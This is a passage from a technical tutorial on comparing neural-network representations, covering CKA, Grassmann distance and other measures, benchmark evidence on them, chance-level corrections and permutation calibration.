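A penalty on the weights favours strong patterns because a readout needs large weights to use a weak one. The best readout multiplies the part of the target that lies along each pattern by that pattern's eigenvalue. In Model D, the contrast of inputs 1 and 3 with inputs 2 and 4 therefore counts 100 times as much as the other contrast. In Model E the weighting is reversed, so the two readouts rarely agree. If the penalty is on the size of the readout instead, the best readout is the part of the target that lies in the subspace, whatever the patterns' strength. If we first reduce each layer to its p strongest patterns, the average agreement is then the mean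 squared cosine of the principal angles. Grassmann distance is another summary of the same angles.

CKA compares what later layers can extract using small weights, while Grassmann distance compares what they can extract from the main patterns using weights of any size. Mixing the two penalties gives a measure in between. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar family of measures, based on regularised canonical correlation analysis (CCA), that runs from CCA through linear regression to linear CKA.

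These are averages over random targets, but researchers care about specific properties, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. To study one of these properties, they can fix it as the target and compare the two readouts directly. Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the targets on which two networks agree most and least.

### Choosing a measure

CKA is the better choice for checking whether two networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. It works well for matching layers across training runs, since strong patterns tend to recur across runs. It also works well for finding layers that barely change the representation. CKA is also appropriate for systems that use distances or cosine similarities between activations, for example to search for similar documents, because these depend on the strength of each pattern.

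Grassmann distance is the better choice for testing whether two networks share their main contrasts among inputs, whatever the strength of those contrasts. It is useful when differences in scale are arbitrary or already known, or when one pattern is so strong that it would determine CKA by itself. But it requires a defensible value of p, ideally at a clear gap in the eigenvalues of both networks. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, CKA is safer because it has no cut-off.

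Hu and colleagues used both measures on their language models. They used CKA to compare relational structure and Grassmann distance to test whether changes of context produce the same main patterns.

*Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) uses a subspace measure, the mean cosine of the principal angles, to test whether a model's embeddings of a graph's nodes span the same subspace as certain eigenvectors derived from the graph. Comparing the eigenvectors one by one would be meaningless on a torus, because some of them have equal eigenvalues and any rotation among those is equally valid. The measure ignores any rescaling of the embeddings, so the paper assesses separately whether each direction has the right scale.

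Direct tests give better evidence than either measure. Training a classifier on a network's activations can test whether the network represents a particular property, and comparing two networks' outputs can test whether they behave alike.

### What to report

Either measure is hard to interpret without the number of inputs, both widths, any centring or rescaling of the activations, and the eigenvalues of both networks. For a CKA score, readers also need to know the kernel and estimator. For a Grassmann distance, they need the value of p, the reason for choosing it and the maximum possible distance for that p, preferably with results for several other values of p. The list of eigenvalues should then include at least the first p + 1, to show whether there is a gap after the pth.

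*Fisher-IRG* (2026) follows some of this advice. The paper uses Grassmann distance to test whether a method recovers the same subspace from different samples. It reports results for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, comparing each against a random baseline subspace of the same size. It also reports the cosine similarity between individual basis vectors. If the subspace is stable but the individual vectors are not, interpreting each vector as a separate feature would be a mistake.

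### What a disagreement means

If CKA is low but the Grassmann distance is small, as with Models D and E, the two networks have the same main patterns with different strengths. The eigenvalues should show which patterns are stronger in each network. Whether the difference in strength matters depends on how the activations are used. A trained linear layer could compensate for it, but a search for the nearest neighbour of input 1 would return input 3 in Model D and input 2 in Model E.

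If CKA is high but the Grassmann distance is large, as with Models D and F, the dominant patterns match and some weaker ones do not. These mismatched patterns could be important or just noise that a smaller p would have excluded. Computing the distance for each value of p shows where the mismatch begins. If the mismatched patterns carry information about a known property of the inputs, a linear classifier should predict that property more accurately from one network than from the other.

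One can test whether differences in pattern strength explain a disagreement between CKA and Grassmann distance by keeping the p strongest patterns of each network, setting their eigenvalues to 1, and recomputing CKA. With p = 2, the score for Models D and E rises from 0.02 to 1, so strength was the only difference between them. The score for Models D and F falls from 0.9999 to 0.5, because they share one pattern out of two.

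### Procrustes distance, RSA and nearest neighbours

Three other measures are common alternatives.

Procrustes distance, which compares two representations after rotating one to fit the other, depends less on the strongest patterns than CKA does. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees that their readouts are close on average. However, readouts that are close on average do not guarantee a small Procrustes distance when the difference between the two Gram matrices is spread over many dimensions.

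*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes one version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that uses a rank correlation, so only the order of the table's entries matters, not their size.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations share, averaged over all inputs. It suits questions about which inputs a network represents most similarly. With mKNN, Gröger and colleagues still found agreement between vision and language models after correcting for chance.

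The table shows all of these measures for the two cases. Procrustes similarity here is the cosine of the angle that remains after rotation.

| Measure | Models D and E | Models D and F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| Grassmann distance, p = 2 (maximum 2.22) | 0 | 1.57 |
| Grassmann distance, p = 1 (maximum 1.57) | 1.57 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.50 | 0.50 |
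| mKNN, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |

RSA gives the same score in both cases because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. In Models D and F, some pairs of inputs are 10 units apart and others 10.05, and the two models put these pairs in opposite orders. This tiny discrepancy lowers the rank correlation as much as the far larger one between Models D and E. With hundreds of inputs and a wide range of distances, such small reversals usually have much less effect.

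### Sensitivity and specificity

These examples show what the measures respond to, but not which differences between real networks matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes testing measures on networks with known differences. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it responds little to other changes.

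Their test of specificity used five pairs of BERT language models that differed in their random seeds. Corresponding layers of two such models should be fairly similar. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance made this distinction only for layers four or five positions apart.

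To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. They counted the change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between models with different seeds. The table shows the results for the last layer, where the classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

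| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until most of the useful information was gone. The same problem occurs with Models D and F, where two layers share their strongest pattern but differ in a weaker one.

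Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each one, they chose the most accurate network or layer as a reference and measured how far every other representation was from it. They then correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. A higher rank correlation means that the measure is a better guide to the difference in accuracy. The results for language models were:

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
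| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed and layer | Classifier, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Classifier, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Classifier, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
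| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA was the best measure for differences between layers but the worst for deleted components. Procrustes distance was always close to the best measure in the first four rows, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a consistent baseline. None of the measures was very useful in the last two rows, or in a similar test with image classifiers and corrupted photographs.

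The fourth row also weakens the case for the original specificity test. The models in that benchmark differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures, computed from activations on ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences. Some of the variation in representations between seeds therefore reflects real differences in behaviour, and a measure completely insensitive to that variation would miss them.

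Ding and colleagues explain the results using layers like Models D and E, which have the same singular vectors but different singular values. CCA-based measures don't detect this difference, and CKA depends mainly on the largest singular values, whereas Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between all the singular values. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA-based measures are too sensitive to random seeds because they give too much weight to weak components, which are mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) adds that CCA is also sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's strongest pattern is far stronger than its weakest.

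### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, carried out a much broader comparison. Their benchmark applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The tests are:

1. **Accuracy difference.** Among models that differ only in their seed, do less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy?
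2. **Output difference.** Do they go with larger differences in individual predictions?
3. **Label randomisation.** The researchers trained groups of models on labels that were correct, partly random or fully random. Are models from the same group more similar than models from different groups?
4. **Shortcuts.** They added an artificial feature to the training data that revealed the correct label, and varied how often it was reliable. Can the measure tell the groups apart?
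5. **Augmentation.** They varied how much of the training data had been altered in ways that do not change the label. Can the measure tell these groups apart?
6. **Layer monotonicity.** Are nearby layers of a network more similar than distant ones?

No measure was best everywhere. The table shows where several of the 24 measures placed in each domain when ordered by median rank across all tests, datasets and architectures.

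| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 11th | 1st | 8th |
| Procrustes distance | 10th | 7th | 6th |
| RSA | 2nd | 5th | 13th |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 7th | 12th | 1st |
| SVCCA | 19th | 8th | 22nd |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 22nd | 17th | 16th |
| Eigenspace overlap | 18th | 23rd | 14th |

Jaccard similarity is similar to mKNN, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that are neighbours in either network. Eigenspace overlap is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two layers' full subspaces, divided by the dimension of the larger subspace.

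For language models, the ranking supports CKA as a default, along with distance correlation, a related measure that came second. But the ranks of most measures varied greatly from test to test. The next table gives detailed results for one architecture and dataset in each domain, in the order graphs, language (BERT) and vision (ResNet-18). The scores for tests 1, 2 and 6 are rank correlations. In tests 3 to 5, a score of 1 means every pair of models from the same group was more similar than every pair from different groups.

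| Test | CKA | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy difference | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 |
| Label randomisation | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 |
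| Layer monotonicity | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 |

CKA beat both CCA-based measures in 11 of the 18 comparisons, tied with the better one in three and lost in four. Its advantage was clearest for differences in individual predictions and for shortcuts. Although CKA was the best measure on average for language models, it was almost unrelated to differences in accuracy between BERT models and was poor at detecting which of them had learned to use a shortcut.

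Preprocessing also affected how measures ranked in the benchmark. Two of the 24 measures were versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to the same overall size. The scaled version came 10th, 7th and 6th in the three domains, and the unscaled version came 5th, 4th and 11th.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that they could not fully control what their models learned. Two models from the same group might solve the task in different ways, and a measure that correctly detected the difference would then lose points. They also used only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer monotonicity, so the rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

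### Telling model families apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used model family as the known difference. They compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels, and tested how well each measure separated the families. Their main score was d-prime, the gap between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread. D-prime was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching of individual units, 3.03 for Procrustes alignment and 2.02 for linear prediction of one network's activations from the other's.

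Linear prediction, like a subspace measure, is unaffected by stretching the predictor's activations. Its low score suggests that the strength of patterns, which RSA and CKA take into account, helps distinguish architectures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports the same general result, but proposes that the information a linear readout can extract may be more consistent across families than the geometry is. In that case, linear prediction scored poorly because it correctly found what the families have in common. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes families ought to differ.

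### Evidence on Grassmann distance

None of these benchmarks tests Grassmann distance. It is absent from the comparisons by Ding and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the 24 measures in ReSi, Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, and Gröger and colleagues' experiments on chance similarity.

The measures in the benchmarks most similar to Grassmann distance are SVCCA and eigenspace overlap, which also depend on principal angles. Neither did well in ReSi, apart from SVCCA's eighth place for language models. But these results are only weak evidence about Grassmann distance, because eigenspace overlap includes every pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, however weak, and SVCCA usually keeps far more patterns than a Grassmann distance with a small p. If noise in the weak patterns caused the poor results, a small p might avoid it.

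The case for Grassmann distance therefore rests on its definition, which guarantees that a distance of 0 means two networks have the same leading subspace. There is no comparable evidence that a larger distance, for example half the maximum, corresponds to a meaningful difference in training or behaviour. The ReSi code is public and designed for adding new measures, so researchers could test Grassmann distance at several values of p without training new models.

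### Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

Benchmarks that use predictions as the ground truth rely on representations and outputs varying together. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have almost the same outputs but very different representations.

The proof by Nielsen and colleagues applies to models in which the probability of an output y for an input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's final activation vector for the input and g(y) is a vector assigned to the output. This family includes many language models and image classifiers. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map relates their activations. Nielsen and colleagues show that if the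 probabilities are only almost the same, the activations need not be close to linearly related.

A small example shows why. Two classifiers with two units each receive one image from each of four classes:

| Image | First classifier | Second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In both classifiers, the vector for each class points in the same direction as the activations for that class but is 10 times as long, so both give every image a probability of about 99.99% of belonging to the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is only about 0.0005. However, the activations for cats point in the opposite direction to those for ships in the first classifier and to those for dogs in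 the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. CKA is 0.5, and the Grassmann distance with p = 2 is 1.57.

Making the class vectors longer brings the outputs even closer together without changing the activations. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations never rose above 0.001. If all the canonical correlations are close to 0, every cell in the table of overlaps is too, so CKA would be close to 0 and Grassmann distance over all the dimensions would be close to its maximum.

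The proof shows that such pairs of models exist, not that training tends to produce them. Nielsen and colleagues did find a similar rearrangement when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the final layer. In one training run, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another they lay between those for cars and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. They are a good example of similar performance with different representations, but a weaker example of similar outputs, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

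These results affect how to interpret the first two ReSi tests, which score a measure lower if it shows a large difference between models whose predictions are nearly the same. The models' representations may still differ, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean the measure is flawed.

KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to improbable outputs. In the example, the classifiers differ in whether they rate "dog" or "ship" as more probable for a cat, but both give these classes tiny probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that improbable outputs also count. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the final layer. The guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.000125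 for a layer of 4,000 units. Their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. However, in experiments with small networks on synthetic data, widening the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units made both the output distributions and the representations more similar on average.

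## How unrelated representations come to look similar

Two layers of independent random numbers, each with 8,192 units, have a CKA of about 0.89 on 1,024 inputs, even though they are unrelated. Grassmann distance has a similar problem, because two random subspaces are almost never exactly perpendicular. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further.

### The chance level of CKA

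Suppose every activation in two layers is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is 0. The covariance calculated from n inputs is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with a variance of 1/(n − 1), so its square is 1/(n − 1) on average. CKA adds up these squares, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. If the layers have widths d₁ and d₂, there are d₁d₂ pairs of units, and the expected sum is

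E‖C‖² = d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

where C is the cross-covariance matrix. Gröger and colleagues prove this result without assuming that the noise is Gaussian.

The denominator of CKA uses the same kind of sum for each layer compared with itself. In a layer of width d, the variances of the units contribute about d, and the chance covariances between different units contribute about d²/(n − 1). For Gaussian noise, the exact expected total is d(n + d)/(n − 1). If both layers have width d, dividing the first sum by the second gives

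chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

This is approximate because it divides one average by another, but the error is small when n and d are large.

| Width | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,240 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Keeping the chance level below 0.05 takes more than 19 times as many inputs as units, or about 78,000 inputs for a layer of 4,096 units.

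*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the chance level between layers of different widths, which is the geometric mean of their two values of d/(n + d). A layer of 128 units and one of 8,192 would have a chance CKA of 0.31 on 1,024 inputs.

The chance level of mKNN, however, does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues prove that it is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

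### Why real activations have a lower chance level

The table applies only to noise with equal variance in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many units are correlated, so a layer with thousands of units may have only a few dozen effective dimensions.

The chance level for a real pair of layers can be calculated from their centred Gram matrices, K and L. Re-pairing the inputs at random reorders the rows and columns of L. Averaged over all possible orders, each diagonal cell of L becomes tr(L)/n, where tr(L) is the sum of the diagonal. Each of the other cells becomes −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)), because every row of a centred table adds up to 0. The average inner product with K is therefore tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1). Reordering does not change the norms, so the average CKA is exactly

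√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, calculated from the eigenvalues of K and L.

Gaussian noise with 8,192 units and 1,024 inputs has a participation ratio of about 909, close to the maximum of 1,023, so the formula again gives a chance level of 0.89. If two real layers of the same width each had a participation ratio of 50, their chance level would be only 0.05.

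With very few inputs, the chance level is high even for narrow layers. Models A and B have participation ratios of 2 and 1, so their average CKA over all re-pairings of the four inputs is √2/3 ≈ 0.47. Two-thirds of the re-pairings give 0.71 and the rest give 0. The correct pairing also gives 0.71, so that score is no evidence of a relationship between the models.

### Width also inflates real similarity

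Measured CKA is too high in wide layers even when the layers share a real signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two layers that each mix a common Gaussian signal with independent Gaussian noise. If the signal accounts for a share ρ of each unit's variance, the true CKA, with unlimited inputs, is ρ². But if the number of inputs is fixed and the width grows without limit, the measured CKA approaches 1, whatever the value of ρ.

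For finite widths, repeating the earlier calculation with the shared signal included gives

measured CKA ≈ (nρ² + d) / (n + d)

The measured CKA is a weighted average of the true value and 1, and the weight on 1 grows with the width. If the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value on 1,024 inputs is about 0.33 at width 128, 0.63 at width 1,024 and 0.92 at width 8,192. A comparison of small and large models on the same inputs could therefore show rising similarity when the true similarity has not changed.

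Irrelevant noise pushes a layer's Gram matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The same thing happens here in both layers, so their Gram matrices become nearly identical even if the layers share little signal.

Gröger and colleagues also tested the effect of width on trained vision transformers. Within each of two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, they compared models that differed in width but had the same training objective, data and type of architecture. All comparisons used the final layer and the same 1,024 images. For each pair of models, they re-paired the images at random many times to find a threshold that chance scores rarely exceeded. This threshold rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

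The average score after re-pairing depends only on the participation ratios and the number of inputs, so the result suggests that wider models in these families have more effective dimensions. It supports a correction that depends on the model, but it does not measure how much of any particular CKA score was due to width.

Gröger and colleagues also gave the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks. Ordinary CKA rose with width, but the score corrected by shuffling stayed at zero, so they attributed the rise to width alone. That explanation cannot hold for all random networks. When a random linear layer has many more units than its inputs have dimensions, it nearly preserves the inner products between inputs, so two such layers given the same inputs have almost the same relational structure. Chun and colleagues use a similar pair of random linear populations as their example of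 perfect alignment.

### The unbiased estimator of HSIC

Most of the chance similarity comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. Each diagonal cell contains an input's squared length, which is positive in both layers even if the layers are unrelated. In noise of width d, the product of two corresponding diagonal cells is about d², while the off-diagonal products average about 0. The n diagonal products add up to about nd². Dividing by (n − 1)², as HSIC does, gives about d²/n, which is almost exactly the chance covariance calculated earlier.

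Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived an estimator of HSIC that leaves out these self-comparisons. They wanted to find which features of a dataset were most useful for predicting a label. Their estimator starts from the uncentred Gram matrices and sets both diagonals to 0. If kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in the resulting tables, the estimate is

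HSICᵤ = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the two tables, and the other two replace ordinary centring without bringing self-comparisons back in. Ordinary centring spreads each diagonal value across its row and column, so deleting the diagonal afterwards would not fully remove the self-comparisons.

Song and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over random samples of inputs equals the true HSIC. They also show that, for bounded kernels, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

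Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator. For Models A and B, it gives 0.50, compared with 0.71 for ordinary CKA. The score can also be negative. Two single-unit models with activations (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have an ordinary CKA of 0, the lowest possible value, but a debiased CKA of −0.50. This is because unrelated layers have some positive agreement on average, and these two have less. A slightly negative score is therefore normal for unrelated layers. It does not mean that one layer has reversed the relations in the other, since reversing the sign of every activation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

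Papers call the result "unbiased", "debiased" or "corrected" CKA. "Unbiased" is misleading, since no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, used the corrected version to compare how ten text models arrange scientific publications, but cautioned that the correction does not remove all statistical bias.

### Tests on random and shuffled data

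Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on independent Gaussian matrices with 1,024 rows each. One matrix had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. The chance formula predicts that ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. In the test, ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns. Debiased CKA and an older correction to the RV coefficient, which also removes the diagonal, both correctly showed no similarity.

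They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with human brain activity. The functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data came from three people viewing 720 images. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired fMRI data than for shuffled data, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and positive for some correctly paired fMRI data. Debiased CKA also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual regions are most similar to early layers of the classifiers, and later regions to later layers.

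As Murphy and colleagues shuffled more of the images, the scores fell gradually for the primary visual cortex but did not change for a region with no detectable alignment.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly reflects a general structure typical of brain data, which would explain why shuffling made so little difference. The formula for re-paired inputs provides a simpler explanation. Shuffling keeps each layer's eigenvalues the same, so the chance level stays the same too. If the real relationship is weak, the chance level makes up most of the score both before and after shuffling.

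### The bias from sampling few units

Debiased CKA can be too low when the measured units are a small sample of a larger population. Electrodes in a brain, for example, record only a tiny fraction of its neurons. Chun and colleagues show that, if every unit has the same variance, the expected score is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of units sampled, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios we would get with unlimited inputs and units. If we sample 200 units from each of two perfectly aligned populations with participation ratios of 300, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1, and adding more inputs does not correct this.

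This bias comes from the denominator, which measures each layer's similarity to itself. Removing the diagonal of the Gram matrix eliminates comparisons between an input and itself, but each sampled unit still appears on both sides of the comparison. This inflates the layer's self-similarity and so lowers CKA. The numerator is not inflated in this way if the two samples contain different units.

Chun and colleagues therefore proposed an estimator that also leaves out comparisons between a unit and itself. They tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. When they compared separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same monkey, for which the true CKA should be 1, the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Ordinary and debiased CKA were much lower and depended on the number of electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the new estimates were lower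 for regions that process an image later: about 0.6 for V1 (the primary visual cortex), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex.

These results also mean that Murphy and colleagues' random-matrix test cannot show whether debiased CKA still depends on the number of units. Debiased CKA stayed at zero for all numbers of columns, but the bias from sampling units multiplies the true CKA by a factor below 1, so it would leave a true value of zero unchanged.

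Whether to correct for unit sampling depends on whether the measured units stand for a larger population. Researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so there is no larger population to estimate, and debiased CKA is the natural choice. This distinction helps explain why Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at all widths, far above debiased CKA, in simulations by Gröger and colleagues with a shared signal. If the noise is independent in each unit, it averages out over an unlimited population and leaves only the shared signal, so a value near 1 can be correct for the population but too high for the units measured.

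### The chance level for subspaces

Centred sample space has n − 1 dimensions. A random unit vector in this space has an average squared projection of p/(n − 1) onto any fixed p-dimensional subspace. A second p-dimensional subspace has p perpendicular unit vectors, so if it is random, the squared cosines of the principal angles have an expected sum of

E[Σ cos² θᵢ] = p² / (n − 1)

*Grassmannian diffusion maps based dimension reduction and classification for high-dimensional data* (2020) uses this sum as a similarity measure and notes that it grows like p².

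With p = 20 and n = 1,000, the expected sum of squared cosines is 400/999 = 0.40, out of a possible 20. The average squared cosine is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. An approximation in *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) gives about 74 degrees for the smallest of the 20 angles. The Grassmann distance is about 6.50, or 93% of its maximum of 7.02.

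As p grows, random subspaces get closer together relative to the maximum distance. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the distribution of the angles between random subspaces in high dimensions. For 1,000 inputs, it gives these approximate distances:

| p | Average squared cosine | Chance distance | Maximum distance | Chance as share of maximum |
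| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.005 | 3.38 | 3.51 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.020 | 6.50 | 7.02 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 83% |
| 250 | 0.250 | 17.9 | 24.8 | 72% |
| 499 | 0.499 | 20.3 | 35.1 | 58% |

In the last row, each subspace fills about half of the space, and Aubrun shows that the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. If p is larger, the subspaces have to intersect. With p = 600, they share at least 201 dimensions, so at least 201 of the angles are 0.

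By these figures, a distance of 85% of the maximum is smaller than expected by chance when p = 20 but larger when p = 100.

The layer's width does not appear in these formulas. For a fixed p, a layer of 8,192 units has the same chance level as one of 128 if its leading subspace is random. Width can still matter indirectly if researchers choose p by a rule that keeps more patterns in wider layers.

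### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 scores. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of these will usually be well above the average.

Suppose that chance scores have mean μ, and that high scores are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with spread σ. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of M such scores is at most

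μ + 3σ√(log M)

The bound holds even when the scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers of a model are usually similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 1 standard deviation above the mean for two 2-layer models, 2.9 for the 12-layer and 24-layer models, and 4.0 for two 128-layer models. The inflation grows slowly with depth, but it always raises the maximum more for deeper models.

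Gröger and colleagues built pairs of synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers. Each layer consisted of independent Gaussian noise, with eight times as many units as inputs. The highest CKA between any two layers of the paired models rose with the number of layers, although no layer in one model was related to any layer in the other. Correcting each layer pair's score separately and then taking the maximum did not remove this inflation. It disappeared only when the researchers shuffled the inputs, repeated the search across all layer pairs, and compared the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

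The size of this effect depends on how much chance scores vary, which depends mainly on the number of inputs. If each layer has only one pattern, CKA is a squared correlation, and its standard deviation under chance is about √2/n for n inputs, or 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. The best of 16,384 independent pairs would score about 0.02 with 1,024 inputs and about 0.3 with 50. With a thousand or more inputs, width is therefore likely to be a much larger source of error in CKA than this random variation.

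However, layers within a model can have different chance levels of CKA. Searching for the highest ordinary CKA favours layers with high participation ratios, even if other layers share more real structure. Deeper models are often wider, so both depth and width can raise their scores.

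## Permutation calibration step by step

The chance level of a similarity score depends on the measure, the number of inputs and the effective dimensions of each layer. Permutation calibration estimates this level from the two networks by randomly re-pairing their inputs a few hundred times.

Statisticians have used tests of this kind for decades. Gröger and colleagues turned the test into a corrected similarity score, and Hu and colleagues applied it to both CKA and Grassmann distance.

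### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the pairing of inputs carries no information. If it is true, knowing that row 7 of both matrices comes from the same word doesn't help predict one row from the other, and the true pairing is statistically no different from a random one.

Shuffling the rows of one representation matrix changes only which rows of the other matrix they are paired with. The layer keeps its width, eigenvalues, outliers and the distances between its activation vectors. The shuffled scores therefore show how similar two layers with these properties would look if they were unrelated.

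Each permutation has to move whole rows, so the rows and columns of the Gram matrix move together. Josse and Holmes warn that shuffling individual cells of the table is a different test. With four inputs, the six cells above the diagonal have 720 arrangements, but only 24 correspond to reordering the inputs.

### The procedure

Before starting, choose a level α, which is the highest acceptable rate of false positives (usually 0.05), and a number of shuffles K. Then:

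1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix at random, leave the other as it is, and compute the score again. Do this K times, starting from the original order each time.
3. Pool the observed score with the K shuffled scores and sort all K + 1 of them from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).
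6. Compute the calibrated score:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

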